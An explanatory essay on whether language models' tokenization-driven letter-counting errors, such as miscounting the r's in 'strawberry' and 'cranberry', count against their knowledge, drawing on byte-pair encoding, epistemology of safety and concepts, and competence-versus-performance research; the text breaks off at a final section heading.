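# Whether failures caused by tokenization count against a language model's knowledge

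## The question, and how a language model reads text

A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into chunks called tokens, each often a word or part of one, which the model receives as single numbered units. Models are known to miscount the letters in ordinary words, and tokenization is the usual explanation. Whether such errors show that a model lacks knowledge depends partly on how the model and tokenizer work and partly on what knowledge is.

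The errors look stranger as models get better at other tasks. On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture states, roughly, that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation would be enough. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) counted 372 results in the same release. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal model produced the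 results, and the average one took about as much computing power as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro.

Just over five months earlier, on 28 April, ChatGPT's official account on X had announced that "at long last" the chatbot could count the r's in "strawberry". Users promptly tried "cranberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) recounts that one of them posted a reply in which ChatGPT gave the word a single r. The site's reporter, using GPT-5.5, got the right answer for "strawberry" but only two r's for "cranberry", which has three. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) described a video from September in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled out "seventeen" correctly but kept insisting that the word has three e's, when it has four.

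OpenAI's proofs came from a model the public could not yet use, while an OpenAI employee said that the voice mode in the video was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1. So nobody has shown one model both proving the Unique Games Conjecture and miscounting the r's in "cranberry". But a smaller version of the puzzle arises whenever a single model can explain what a cranberry is and still get the r's wrong. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, gives the usual explanation, that the model works on word fragments it may or may not have encountered often in training. Yank-Jacobs doubts this explanation because "strawberry" is a very common word, so its fragments should be familiar however a tokenizer splits it. The details of how a model reads text show what this doubt gets right.

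### From text to tokens

If a language model used a fixed list of whole words, it could not process a word outside that list, and new words keep appearing. Using single letters avoids that problem but makes every text a much longer sequence. Tokens are a compromise between words and letters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

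The most common way of choosing the tokens is byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through it on a deliberately silly sample of six words:

set new new renew reset renew

The procedure never merges across a word boundary, and each word keeps the space in front of it, which the table below shows as a dot. The procedure starts with seven units: the space and the letters e, n, r, s, t and w. Suppose the tokenizer numbers them 0 to 6 in that order and gives each new token the next free number. The first eight merges are as follows, with a fixed rule to break ties.

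| Merge | Pair | Times it occurs | New token | Its number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | n + e | 4 | ne | 7 |
| 2 | ne + w | 4 | new | 8 |
| 3 | · + r | 3 | ·r | 9 |
| 4 | ·r + e | 3 | ·re | 10 |
| 5 | · + new | 2 | ·new | 11 |
| 6 | ·re + new | 2 | ·renew | 12 |
| 7 | s + e | 2 | se | 13 |
| 8 | se + t | 2 | set | 14 |

To split a new piece of text, the trained tokenizer breaks each word into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. The word "reset", after a space, becomes ·re and set, and the model receives the numbers 10 and 14. The word "renew", after a space, becomes one token, number 12. At the very beginning of a text, though, lowercase "renew" has no space in front of it, so merges 3, 4 and 6 never apply, and the word becomes r, e and new, which are numbers 3, 1 and 8. The model therefore receives entirely different numbers for the same five letters, and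 nothing about the number 12 indicates that the word has two e's.

Tokenizers for commercial models do the same thing with tens of thousands of merges or more. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about 200,000 tokens, enough for most English words to have their own. These tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text (one per ordinary English letter), so they can represent any input, if necessary by splitting a rare string into small pieces. The merges are based on frequency in the sample, not on syllables or meaning. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the sample is mostly English, so a common Spanish word like *hondo* ("deep") can be split into "h" and "ondo".

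The numbers are arbitrary labels. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) shows the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turning "Hello world!" into 9906, 1917 and 0, where 1917 stands for "world" and the space before it. "Strawberry" behaves like "renew" in the toy example. GPT-4o's tokenizer turns it into a single token, number 101830, when it follows a space and into three tokens ("st", "raw" and "berry") when it doesn't. In an ordinary question about strawberries, the word follows a space, so the model receives 101830.

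Byte-level models instead take in text one byte at a time, which for English means letter by letter. They have been rare so far because longer sequences take more computation to process. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a method, published in *Nature*, for converting an existing model into a byte-level one with less than one percent of the training a new model would need. The converted models are substantially better at tasks such as spelling a word backwards, which is some evidence that the form of the input matters.

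### From tokens to an answer

The model uses a token's number only to look up its embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, passes these embeddings through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the list at every position by mixing in information from other positions, with more weight on those that matter more in context. This is how the list at the word "it" comes to carry information about whatever "it" refers to. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Hidden states reflect little more than the token itself in the early layers and a good deal of the surrounding text by the later ones.

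From the last hidden state the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, in symbols

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

which is the probability of each candidate for the next token given all the tokens so far. The surrounding software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole process again. Training consists of adjusting the model's numerical weights, over an enormous amount of text, so that these predictions improve. Further training on examples of good replies then turns the predictor into something that holds a conversation.

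In the question "How many r's are in strawberry?", the input includes the r in "r's" but none of the r's in "strawberry", because the whole word is a single token, 101830. That token and the token for a lone r are separate entries in the table, and the lookup rules don't link them. If the reply begins with "Two" or "Three", the model has settled the answer before any letter of "strawberry" has appeared in the text.

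A model can still learn which letters go with which token, because its training text contained spelling lists, typing errors, words in capitals and many arguments about the letters in "strawberry". It then recalls a correct spelling from its weights, as it recalls the capital of a country, rather than by inspecting the word. Yank-Jacobs's doubt has force here because a model that has met a token a million times has had a million chances to learn how people use the word, but perhaps only a few hundred to learn its letters. It may therefore be familiar with a token without knowing how to spell it. But a model may have had many chances to learn the letters of a word as common as "strawberry", and in that case tokenization alone is a weak explanation for a wrong count.

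The model can also spell out the word. If it writes "s, t, r, a, w" and so on, each letter is normally its own token, and every later prediction takes those tokens as input. Reasoning models, which generate working before the visible answer, can do this out of the user's sight. How often models still miscount, and at which stage the error occurs, are empirical questions.

### Belief, knowledge and three claims about a strawberry

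Philosophers usually start from the idea that believing something means taking it to be true. In this sense, a person can believe something without saying it or thinking about it. Most people believe that Norway is north of Italy, and they still believe it while asleep. What else belief involves is disputed, and this dispute underlies several of the disagreements about language models.

Knowing something requires at least that you believe it, that it is true, and that you are not right by accident. In the standard example, someone looks at a stopped clock at the moment it happens to show the correct time, and so has a true belief about the time but does not know it. A program can get letter counts right by accident too. If it answered "three" to every question of the form "how many of this letter are in that word?", it would be right about the r's in "strawberry" and "cranberry" and wrong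 about the e's in "seventeen", but it would not know how many there were in any of them.

A person can know a fact by rote, as a child does who has memorised that Canberra is the capital of Australia. TechRadar suggested, based on the "cranberry" failures, that the fix for "strawberry" might have been hard-coded for specific cases. If so, the model did not get its answer by counting, but it may still have known the answer.

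"Know" is also factive, which means that only what is true can be known. Someone can believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia but cannot know it, because it is false. A model that answers that "strawberry" has two r's therefore does not know that there are two. It remains open whether the same model might know that there are three, and whether the mistake is evidence about the rest of what it appears to know.

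Suppose, then, that someone asks a model how many r's there are in "strawberry" and the model answers "two". Three kinds of claim are worth keeping apart:

- The count claim: "strawberry" contains three r's.
- The spelling claim: "strawberry" is spelled s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y.
- An unrelated fact, with no letter content at all, such as that strawberries are edible.

The count claim follows from the spelling claim for anyone who can count to three, but a model that has one may lack the other. The voice mode in Landymore's account spelled "seventeen" correctly and gave a wrong count within a few seconds. A model could also have learned "three" from the many web pages about this question without being able to spell the word. The unrelated fact depends on neither claim, since a person who has never learned to read can still know that strawberries are edible.

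How far does the answer "two" count against each claim? Behaviour alone is an uncertain guide. Millière and Buckner borrow from cognitive science the distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion, and they point out that the two can part company either way. A model may succeed by exploiting a superficial pattern, or fail because of something that has nothing to do with the ability under test. The main views differ over which of these to suspect, and over what believing and knowing amount to in the first place:

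- The miscount shows ignorance, certainly of the count claim, and it gives some reason to suspect that the model's correct answers on other subjects are shallow too.
- The miscount shows a limit on the model's input or performance, much as a slip of the tongue does in a person, and it leaves open whether the model knows all three claims.
- Believing something is having a pattern of dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, and the miscount breaks part of the pattern for the count claim while leaving the pattern for the unrelated fact alone.
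- Information can be available for one purpose and not for another, so a model might have the spelling claim when someone asks for the spelling and lack it when someone asks for a count.
- Knowledge is information stored inside the model, and the place to look for any of the three claims is in the hidden states, whatever the answer was.
- There is no knower here at all, so the miscount takes nothing away from the model's knowledge, and a correct count would have added nothing to it.

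## The case that such failures show a lack of knowledge

People who treat letter-counting errors as evidence of ignorance usually also doubt that the model knows the count when it answers correctly, and some doubt its knowledge of other subjects. Three arguments support this view. Defenders of the models attribute the errors to tokenization instead, and each argument also has its own difficulties.

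### Answers that could easily have been wrong

Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock would have been wrong if they had looked a minute earlier. Many philosophers conclude that you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong about it, a condition they call safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* sets out the main versions. Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false beliefs in situations close to the actual one, while Duncan Pritchard allows a few, but none in the very closest ones. In a related view called reliabilism, Alvin Goldman judges a belief by whether the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs.

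Applied to letters, the argument runs:

1. You know something only if you could not easily have been wrong about it.
2. Some models get the r's in "strawberry" right and the r's in "cranberry" wrong.
3. Such a model could easily have been wrong about "strawberry" too.
4. So it does not know the count claim, even though it answers "three".

Step 3 needs more support than it has. "Strawberry" has three r's in every situation close to the actual one, so the belief that it has three could not easily have been false, however the model arrived at it. Mathematical beliefs raise the same problem. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* discusses Pritchard's example of Mathema, who works out 12 × 13 on a calculator without realizing that it is broken and gives random answers. It happens to show the correct answer, 156. Mathema's belief could not have been false, but he does not know the answer. The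 usual fix is to also count false beliefs about other things that he could easily have formed. For example, the calculator might have shown 157, and Mathema would have believed it.

With this repair, an error about "cranberry" can count against a correct answer about "strawberry" if the model reached both answers by the same method. A model that answers "three" to every question about letters is in Mathema's position. But if a model memorised the count for "strawberry" from web pages and guesses about "cranberry", a wrong guess doesn't count against the correct answer, because it doesn't make the model's memory less dependable.

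The argument depends on what counts as one method. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised it against reliabilism in 1998. When a model says "strawberry" has three r's, it is predicting a token, answering a question in English, answering a question about letters and perhaps recalling a fact about the word. Each description covers a different set of answers with a different error rate, and reliabilism does not specify which to use.

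Suppose that a model answers 900 geography questions, 99% of them correctly, and 100 questions about letters, 60% of them correctly. If "answering questions" is a single method, it gives 951 correct answers out of 1,000. On Goldman's view, the answers about letters then come from a method that is 95% reliable, which overstates how reliable they are. On the safety view, the same method could easily have produced a false belief about letters, so the model would not know that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Neither result is credible, and treating letters and geography as two methods avoids both.

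An example of Sven Bernecker's, which Zhao also discusses, supports this division. Mia walks into a football bar and asks a customer how a World Cup match ended. He knows it was a tie and tells her so. The fans in this bar are reliable about who won, lost or tied, but often get the exact score wrong. Mia seems to know that the match was a tie, even though the customer could easily have given her a false score instead. If so, a source can be unreliable on one question and still give people knowledge about a closely related one, and letters and geography are much less closely related than a match's result and its score.

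Williamson would not use safety to test for knowledge here. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we would credit the person with knowledge. Someone who already thinks the model knows geography can therefore dismiss its errors about letters as too dissimilar to matter, while someone who doubts it can count them as similar enough.

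The safety condition would threaten the model's knowledge of the unrelated fact more directly if small changes in the question often changed the answer. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this sensitivity with instructions such as to write a blog post of at least 400 words. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions, but when it had to succeed on all ten versions of an instruction, its score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%. Some versions changed the requirement, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450". Requiring ten successes is also demanding, because ten independent attempts with a 95.9% chance each would all succeed only 66% of the time. GPT-5's score was higher than that, so its failures were concentrated in some instructions. If factual questions behave similarly, many of a model's correct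 answers are safe against rewording and some are not.

The safety argument is therefore evidence against the claim that a model knows letter counts when it gets some words right and others wrong by the same method. It is evidence against the claim that the model knows how to spell the words only if its spelling is similarly inconsistent. It doesn't count against the model's knowledge of an unrelated fact, such as one about strawberries as food, unless rewording the question also changes the answer.

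### Concepts that should combine

The second argument concerns what it takes to have a thought. Gareth Evans argued in 1982 that thoughts have reusable parts, so someone who can think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep must also be able to think that the cat is asleep. Philosophers call this requirement the generality constraint. Millière and Buckner describe a similar property of language called systematicity, which means that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to explain this property or explain it only by implementing an older kind of system that manipulates symbols by rules.

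For letters, the argument is:

1. Anyone who has the concepts "letter", "r" and "three" can combine them freely with one another and with their other concepts.
2. Models use these words well in some sentences but go wrong when a question combines them in a new way.
3. So the models lack at least one of the concepts.
4. Without all of the concepts, a model cannot believe the count claim, let alone know it.

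Donald Davidson's holism about concepts gives some support to step 3. He held that nobody can have a concept without many true beliefs involving it. To believe that a cat is up an oak tree, you need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and have leaves. Similarly, having the concept of a letter might require believing that written words consist of letters in a fixed order. On this view, a model that got enough of these basic facts wrong would lack the concept, and so would have no beliefs about letters, true or false.

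But a wrong count is poor evidence for step 2. Evans's constraint concerns the ability to form a thought, and people often form false thoughts. A model that answers that "cranberry" has two r's appears to have combined the concepts and reached a false conclusion.

A better example comes from *AI systems still can't count* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The task was to write a short paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spell "CODE". DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and a Gemini model all used the first letters and treated them as the second. This looks more like trouble combining "second" with "letter", since these models can use each word well elsewhere. But o1 pro, a version of ChatGPT, succeeded after "thinking" for just over four minutes. Thinking for that long is unlikely to supply a missing concept, so at least for that model, the difficulty seems to lie in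 carrying out the task.

People also have gaps like this. A reader of the post pointed out that it is easy to list words that begin with p but hard to list words whose third letter is n. Language Log's post *Grok (mis-)counting letters again* (2024) describes asking the chatbot Grok for the number of h's in the opening sentence of the US Declaration of Independence. Grok answered 4 and later 17, but the right answer is 27. A human reader who tried it got 16. These are only anecdotes, but nobody would conclude that this reader lacks the concept of the letter h. If people can meet the generality constraint despite local failures, models should be able to as well.

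In controlled tests, models combine what they have learned well in some ways and poorly in others. Millière and Buckner report that, on artificial datasets, standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar sentence structures but fail almost completely when the test requires a new structure, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training. Researchers later found that quirks in the datasets caused part of this failure, and removing those quirks improved the models' performance significantly.

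The argument is strongest against a model that fails at almost every task involving letters. Such a model may lack the concept of a letter, in which case it knows neither the count claim nor the spelling claim. A model that spells "seventeen" correctly and then miscounts its e's is too competent with letters for this conclusion to apply. The unrelated fact involves the concepts of a strawberry and of eating, so trouble with letters doesn't count against knowing it.

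### Success that breaks under small changes

The third argument is about evidence, and it is the only one that directly threatens a model's answers on every subject:

1. Someone who understands a kind of problem can still solve it when irrelevant details change.
2. Models that succeed on hard tests often fail after such changes.
3. So some of their successes come from a resemblance to training text, without understanding.
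4. A correct answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it knows what it appears to know, whatever the subject.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested step 2 with the "Alice in Wonderland" problem. Models are told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. The researchers wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers and the order of "brothers" and "sisters", and ran each at least 30 times with each type of prompt. On average, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other conventional models scored well below 40%, and many never got it right.

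The average scores obscure large differences between versions of the problem. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. To find out why, the researchers kept the description of the family but asked easier questions, such as how many girls there were. Models that had done badly on the original problem did well on these, and most of the large differences in accuracy disappeared. This rules out tokenization, errors in basic arithmetic and ignorance of family relations as explanations.

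Some of the weaker models' correct answers came from completely wrong reasoning that happened to reach the right number, just as a stopped clock can happen to show the right time. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that when a model acts correctly but explains itself wrongly, its success is this kind of luck and falls short of knowledge.

A good score can also mislead if the model has trained on the test problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the Alice problem became public, solved the original versions almost every time but did badly on a close variant about Alice and her brother Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original had leaked into its training data. When they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original, its score rose from near zero to near perfect on most versions, but it still failed on the variant.

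*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines a different mismatch, between defining a concept and using it. The paper starts from the observation that exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A few well-chosen questions, called a keystone set, can therefore establish that a person understands a concept. If a model answers the keystone questions correctly but misapplies the concept elsewhere, it has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it and then identified them as not rhyming.

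"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and just as often when asked to edit one. When asked to recognise examples, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time (a reported failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing).

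*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. Both points are fair. The post also halves all the failure rates to undo the rescaling, but Mancoridis and colleagues had rescaled only the recognition scores in that experiment, so the 40% figures should not be halved. The study shows that a correct definition is an unreliable sign that these models can use a concept, but without human results it doesn't show how much more reliable that sign would be in people.

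Newer models do better on some of these tests. In the Alice study, the reasoning model o3-mini, from January 2025, scored above 70% on a set of related problems, and its scores varied little between versions of the problems, though the researchers could not rule out that the problems had leaked into its training data. Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models whether their own examples were correct, again on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) varied 100 mathematical word problems in seven ways and found that changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models.

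Some of the earlier drops on those same 100 problems were also uncertain. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated a well-known test that used rewritten versions of those problems. Gemma-7B, a small model, fell from 50% to 25.6% in the original test but only from 48% to 47.7% in the repeat. The drop for Phi-2, another small model, grew from about 12 points to 20.

More recent models can still fail badly when a familiar problem changes in a way that matters. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick by changing the last "Friday" to "Monday", and similarly altered 29 other riddles. Nine models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones,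 while the 100 human participants solved 50.5% and 80.5% respectively. Models were most likely to fail on altered versions of riddles they could recite. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually detected that the trick was gone, but each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles.

All nine models ran without extended reasoning, which can make a large difference to results. Of the 149 puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how familiar puzzles mislead models, the reasoning model o3 solved 89 and GPT-4o solved 44.

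These results justify some suspicion of a model that has done well only on familiar problems. A miscount caused by tokenization adds little to that suspicion, because tokenization was ruled out as the cause of the Alice failures, which probably have a different cause. A single failure should also lower confidence less if a knowledgeable system would often fail in the same way.

Brittleness bears most clearly on the count claim, since a model that can explain what counting is and still miscounts fits the potemkin pattern. It bears on the spelling claim if the model can spell a word only in a familiar kind of question. It is harder to use against the unrelated fact that strawberries are edible. Mancoridis and colleagues exclude single facts, such as the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth, because a single fact has no general rule to misapply. The fact that strawberries are edible is much more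 like Lincoln's birth year than like a rhyme scheme, and a model could know it by rote. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) credits models with "animal knowledge" of this sort, which is reliable but comes without access to the reasons that support it. To deny the model even this knowledge, a sceptic would need to show that its answers about eating strawberries also change when the question is asked differently.

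## The case that they show a limit on input or performance, not ignorance

People who blame letter-counting errors on tokenization often compare them to slips of the tongue. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and a model that gives a wrong letter count might likewise know the right one. The comparison relies on the distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, which is speakers' knowledge of their language, and performance, which is their use of it. Performance would match competence only in an ideal speaker with no lapses of memory or attention. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and linguists must infer from it which rules the speaker has mastered.

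Chomsky added that speakers often cannot state these rules and may describe their own knowledge incorrectly. This weakens the suggestion that a model succeeded by luck if it explains its success badly, because most people would also explain their grammar badly.

### Fair tests for infants, chimpanzees and machines

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the distinction to machines, as psychologists already do to infants and animals. Babies drop their toys without seeming to worry that the toys will fall, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised.

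The same approach can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up near people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract for English. So researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak.

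Firestone reports that limits on input or output explain some failures of image-recognition programs but not others. Some programs confidently label a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people given the same kind of list agreed with them more often than chance would predict. In another study, nine programs had to judge whether two shapes were the same, and no limit on input or output explained their failure. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best program was not significantly better than chance after a million examples.

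In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence for language models without assuming a human mind. In their definition, a system is competent at a task if its computations could meet the standard for success under ideal conditions. They criticise the assumption that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence. They call this a form of anthropocentric bias, which roughly means judging models by human standards without good reason.

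The assumption leaves out auxiliary task demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability under test. For example, researchers can test grammar by asking a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or by checking which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Checking the probabilities often gives better results. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. The demand for an explicit judgment qualifies because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being able to answer questions about it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found similar gaps in analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning and word prediction. The gaps were largest in models with fewer parameters and less training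 data, so auxiliary demands are probably a weaker excuse for failures in the largest models.

Counting can be an auxiliary demand. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Models did well on these until researchers shuffled the alphabet. Defenders of the models replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without tools, so the drop in performance need not show that they are bad at analogies. Counting is auxiliary there because the puzzle tests analogy. It is also auxiliary for the spelling claim, since someone could know how to spell "strawberry" without being able to count. For the count claim, however, counting letters is part of the ability under test, so trouble with counting does not excuse a model's failure.

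A model may also need more computation than it gets. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can repeat its internal processing many times before it answers. It was given a sentence to complete about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars "because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. The extra repetitions gave it no new information, so its wrong first answer doesn't show that it lacked the information it needed.

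*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenization, prompt format, and output limits among the factors that can affect performance. An experiment is needed to tell whether tokenization caused a particular miscount.

### Errors that look silly

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever offer a more sweeping defence of models that make silly errors. They hold that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They coin the name "Performance–Existence Fallacy" for treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and wander off mid-conversation, but nobody doubts that they have beliefs.

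A critic might reply that models make more errors than an eight-year-old would. Cappelen and Dever answer that this depends on the tasks, since a model will do better than a child on some sets of problems and worse on others, and the critic has to explain which sets matter. A critic might also object that the errors are too strange. ChatGPT 3.5, for example, gave them Dave Yeates as the record holder for crossing the English Channel on foot, with a time of about five hours and two minutes in 1975. Cappelen and Dever respond that a strange answer counts less against the model once there is a good explanation for it.

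Letter-counting errors are closest to what Cappelen and Dever call bizarre errors, or failures at easy tasks. Someone who gets 3477 + 2508 wrong can probably still add, but someone who thinks that 1 + 1 is 3 may not be able to. Cappelen and Dever also point out that even a sound ability can fail in abnormal conditions. In the hollow mask illusion, people see the inside of a mask as a face that bulges outwards, because human vision works on the assumption that most objects bulge, but nobody concludes from this that they can't see. What is normal for a model may depend on its training, and a question about the letters inside a token might be abnormal for it in the same way.

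Even if this is right, a model could have beliefs and still be ignorant of the count claim, just as an eight-year-old who thinks that St. Louis is the capital of Missouri has plenty of beliefs but does not know what the capital is. Cappelen and Dever also accept that a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes is not of Olympic standard, so poor performance must be at least some evidence that a capacity is missing.

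### The comparison with blindness

The blog post *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* describes the problem as one of perception. It originally claimed that a model could answer the question about token 101830 only by memorising the number of r's. A later footnote withdraws this claim as too strong, because a model could also work out the answer from other things it has memorised.

Lee and Lim (2024) tried to measure this sort of blindness in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*. They gave models ten tasks, each of which was to sort short texts into two groups, for example by whether the words rhymed or whether one letter was a capital. Six models averaged between 44.8% and 60.4% accuracy after seeing 50 examples per task, when guessing would give 50%. Lee and Lim concluded that the look and sound of language are blind spots for models that have learned only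 from text.

Being unable to see letters does not explain all of these results. One task was to spot sentences that repeated a word, as in "fast fast". A repeated word normally gives the model the same token twice, so the repetition was present in the input, yet none of the six models scored above 54%. The models may have struggled to work out the sorting rule, which Lee and Lim deliberately withheld. A model that knew the rule could combine memorised facts, such as that "elephant" starts with e and that e is a vowel. The design therefore allows for models knowing some letters without seeing them. GPT-4o also did much better, and Lee and Lim could not explain why.

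The comparison with blindness holds insofar as the letters are missing from the model's input, much as colour is missing from what a blind person perceives. If a blind person can't tell you the colour of your shirt, you learn nothing about how much else they know, but they still don't know the colour. A limit on input can explain why someone doesn't know something, but it doesn't show that they know it. *A blind spot for large language models* (2023) describes ChatGPT's trouble with palindromes and the look of symbols as ignorance of the physical form of words.

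Models can learn spellings from text, just as blind people can learn from others that strawberries are red. A closer comparison is therefore with someone who hears the word "strawberry" and is asked how many r's it has. They can't see the letters either, but most literate adults can recall them. Someone who answers "two" may never have learned the spelling, but if they answered too quickly, they may well know it.

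The comparison with blindness fails when it comes to confidence. A blind person asked to read a card will usually say that they can't see it, but ChatGPT's voice mode kept insisting on the wrong number of e's in "seventeen". Confidence alone doesn't rule out a perceptual explanation, because people who see the hollow mask illusion also have no sense that anything is wrong. But it suggests a further kind of ignorance, which a limit on input wouldn't excuse. A model may know how to spell a word without knowing that it should spell the word out before counting.

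### A test for performance errors

It is reasonable to call an error a mere performance error if it meets three conditions:

1. The capacity shows when someone removes the obstacle, without teaching the system or giving it the answer.
2. There is evidence of the obstacle apart from the error itself.
3. People would accept the same excuse from a human and would still credit that person with the knowledge.

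The evidence for the tokenization explanation doesn't depend on the model's answers, since anyone can run the tokenizer and see that "strawberry" reaches the model as a single number. By contrast, Cappelen and Dever explain ChatGPT's nonsense about the Channel record by suggesting that it might have a powerful compulsion to answer, even when a question has no correct answer. They offer this only as a possibility, and their only evidence for the compulsion is the nonsense itself.

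The comparison with humans has to do more than excuse the model from blame, as the example of the blind person and the shirt shows. It also has to allow for obstacles that people don't normally face. Firestone recommends one way to do this, which is to put people under the machine's limits. If people read words as code numbers, with 101830 for "strawberry", and had to answer at once, some would probably miscount the r's even though they could spell the word.

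A fair comparison also requires a realistic view of human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is right to ignore performance errors in people but count them in models. If human errors matter too, researchers should compare people and models under matched conditions.

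To apply the test to "strawberry", suppose a model answers "two" and someone then has it spell out the word before answering again. The last row of the table covers a different case, in which the user supplies the spelling.

| Result | Count claim | Spelling claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model spells the word correctly and answers "three" | It can work out the count, but may not have known it before | Good evidence that it knew the spelling all along |
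| It spells the word correctly and still answers "two" | Tokenization no longer excuses the error | Good evidence that it knows the spelling |
| It leaves out an r and answers "two" | It can count letters but does not know the count | Evidence that it does not know the spelling |
| The user supplies the spelling and the model answers "three" | It can count letters | No evidence either way |

In the "seventeen" video, the model spells the word correctly but gives the wrong count, so hidden letters are a weak explanation for that error. Anyone arguing that the error doesn't show ignorance would have to name another obstacle, such as a tendency to stick to an earlier answer, and test for it.

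A model that correctly answers "three" on its second try, but only by spelling out the word, may have known how to find the count without already knowing it. Likewise, someone who can multiply 17 by 23 on paper need not have known beforehand that the answer is 391. (Some theories of belief are more willing to count an answer as believed if the thinker can work it out quickly.) The performance defence is therefore stronger for the spelling claim than for the count claim, and strongest for the unrelated fact, which involves no letters.

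### Whether the distinction can excuse anything

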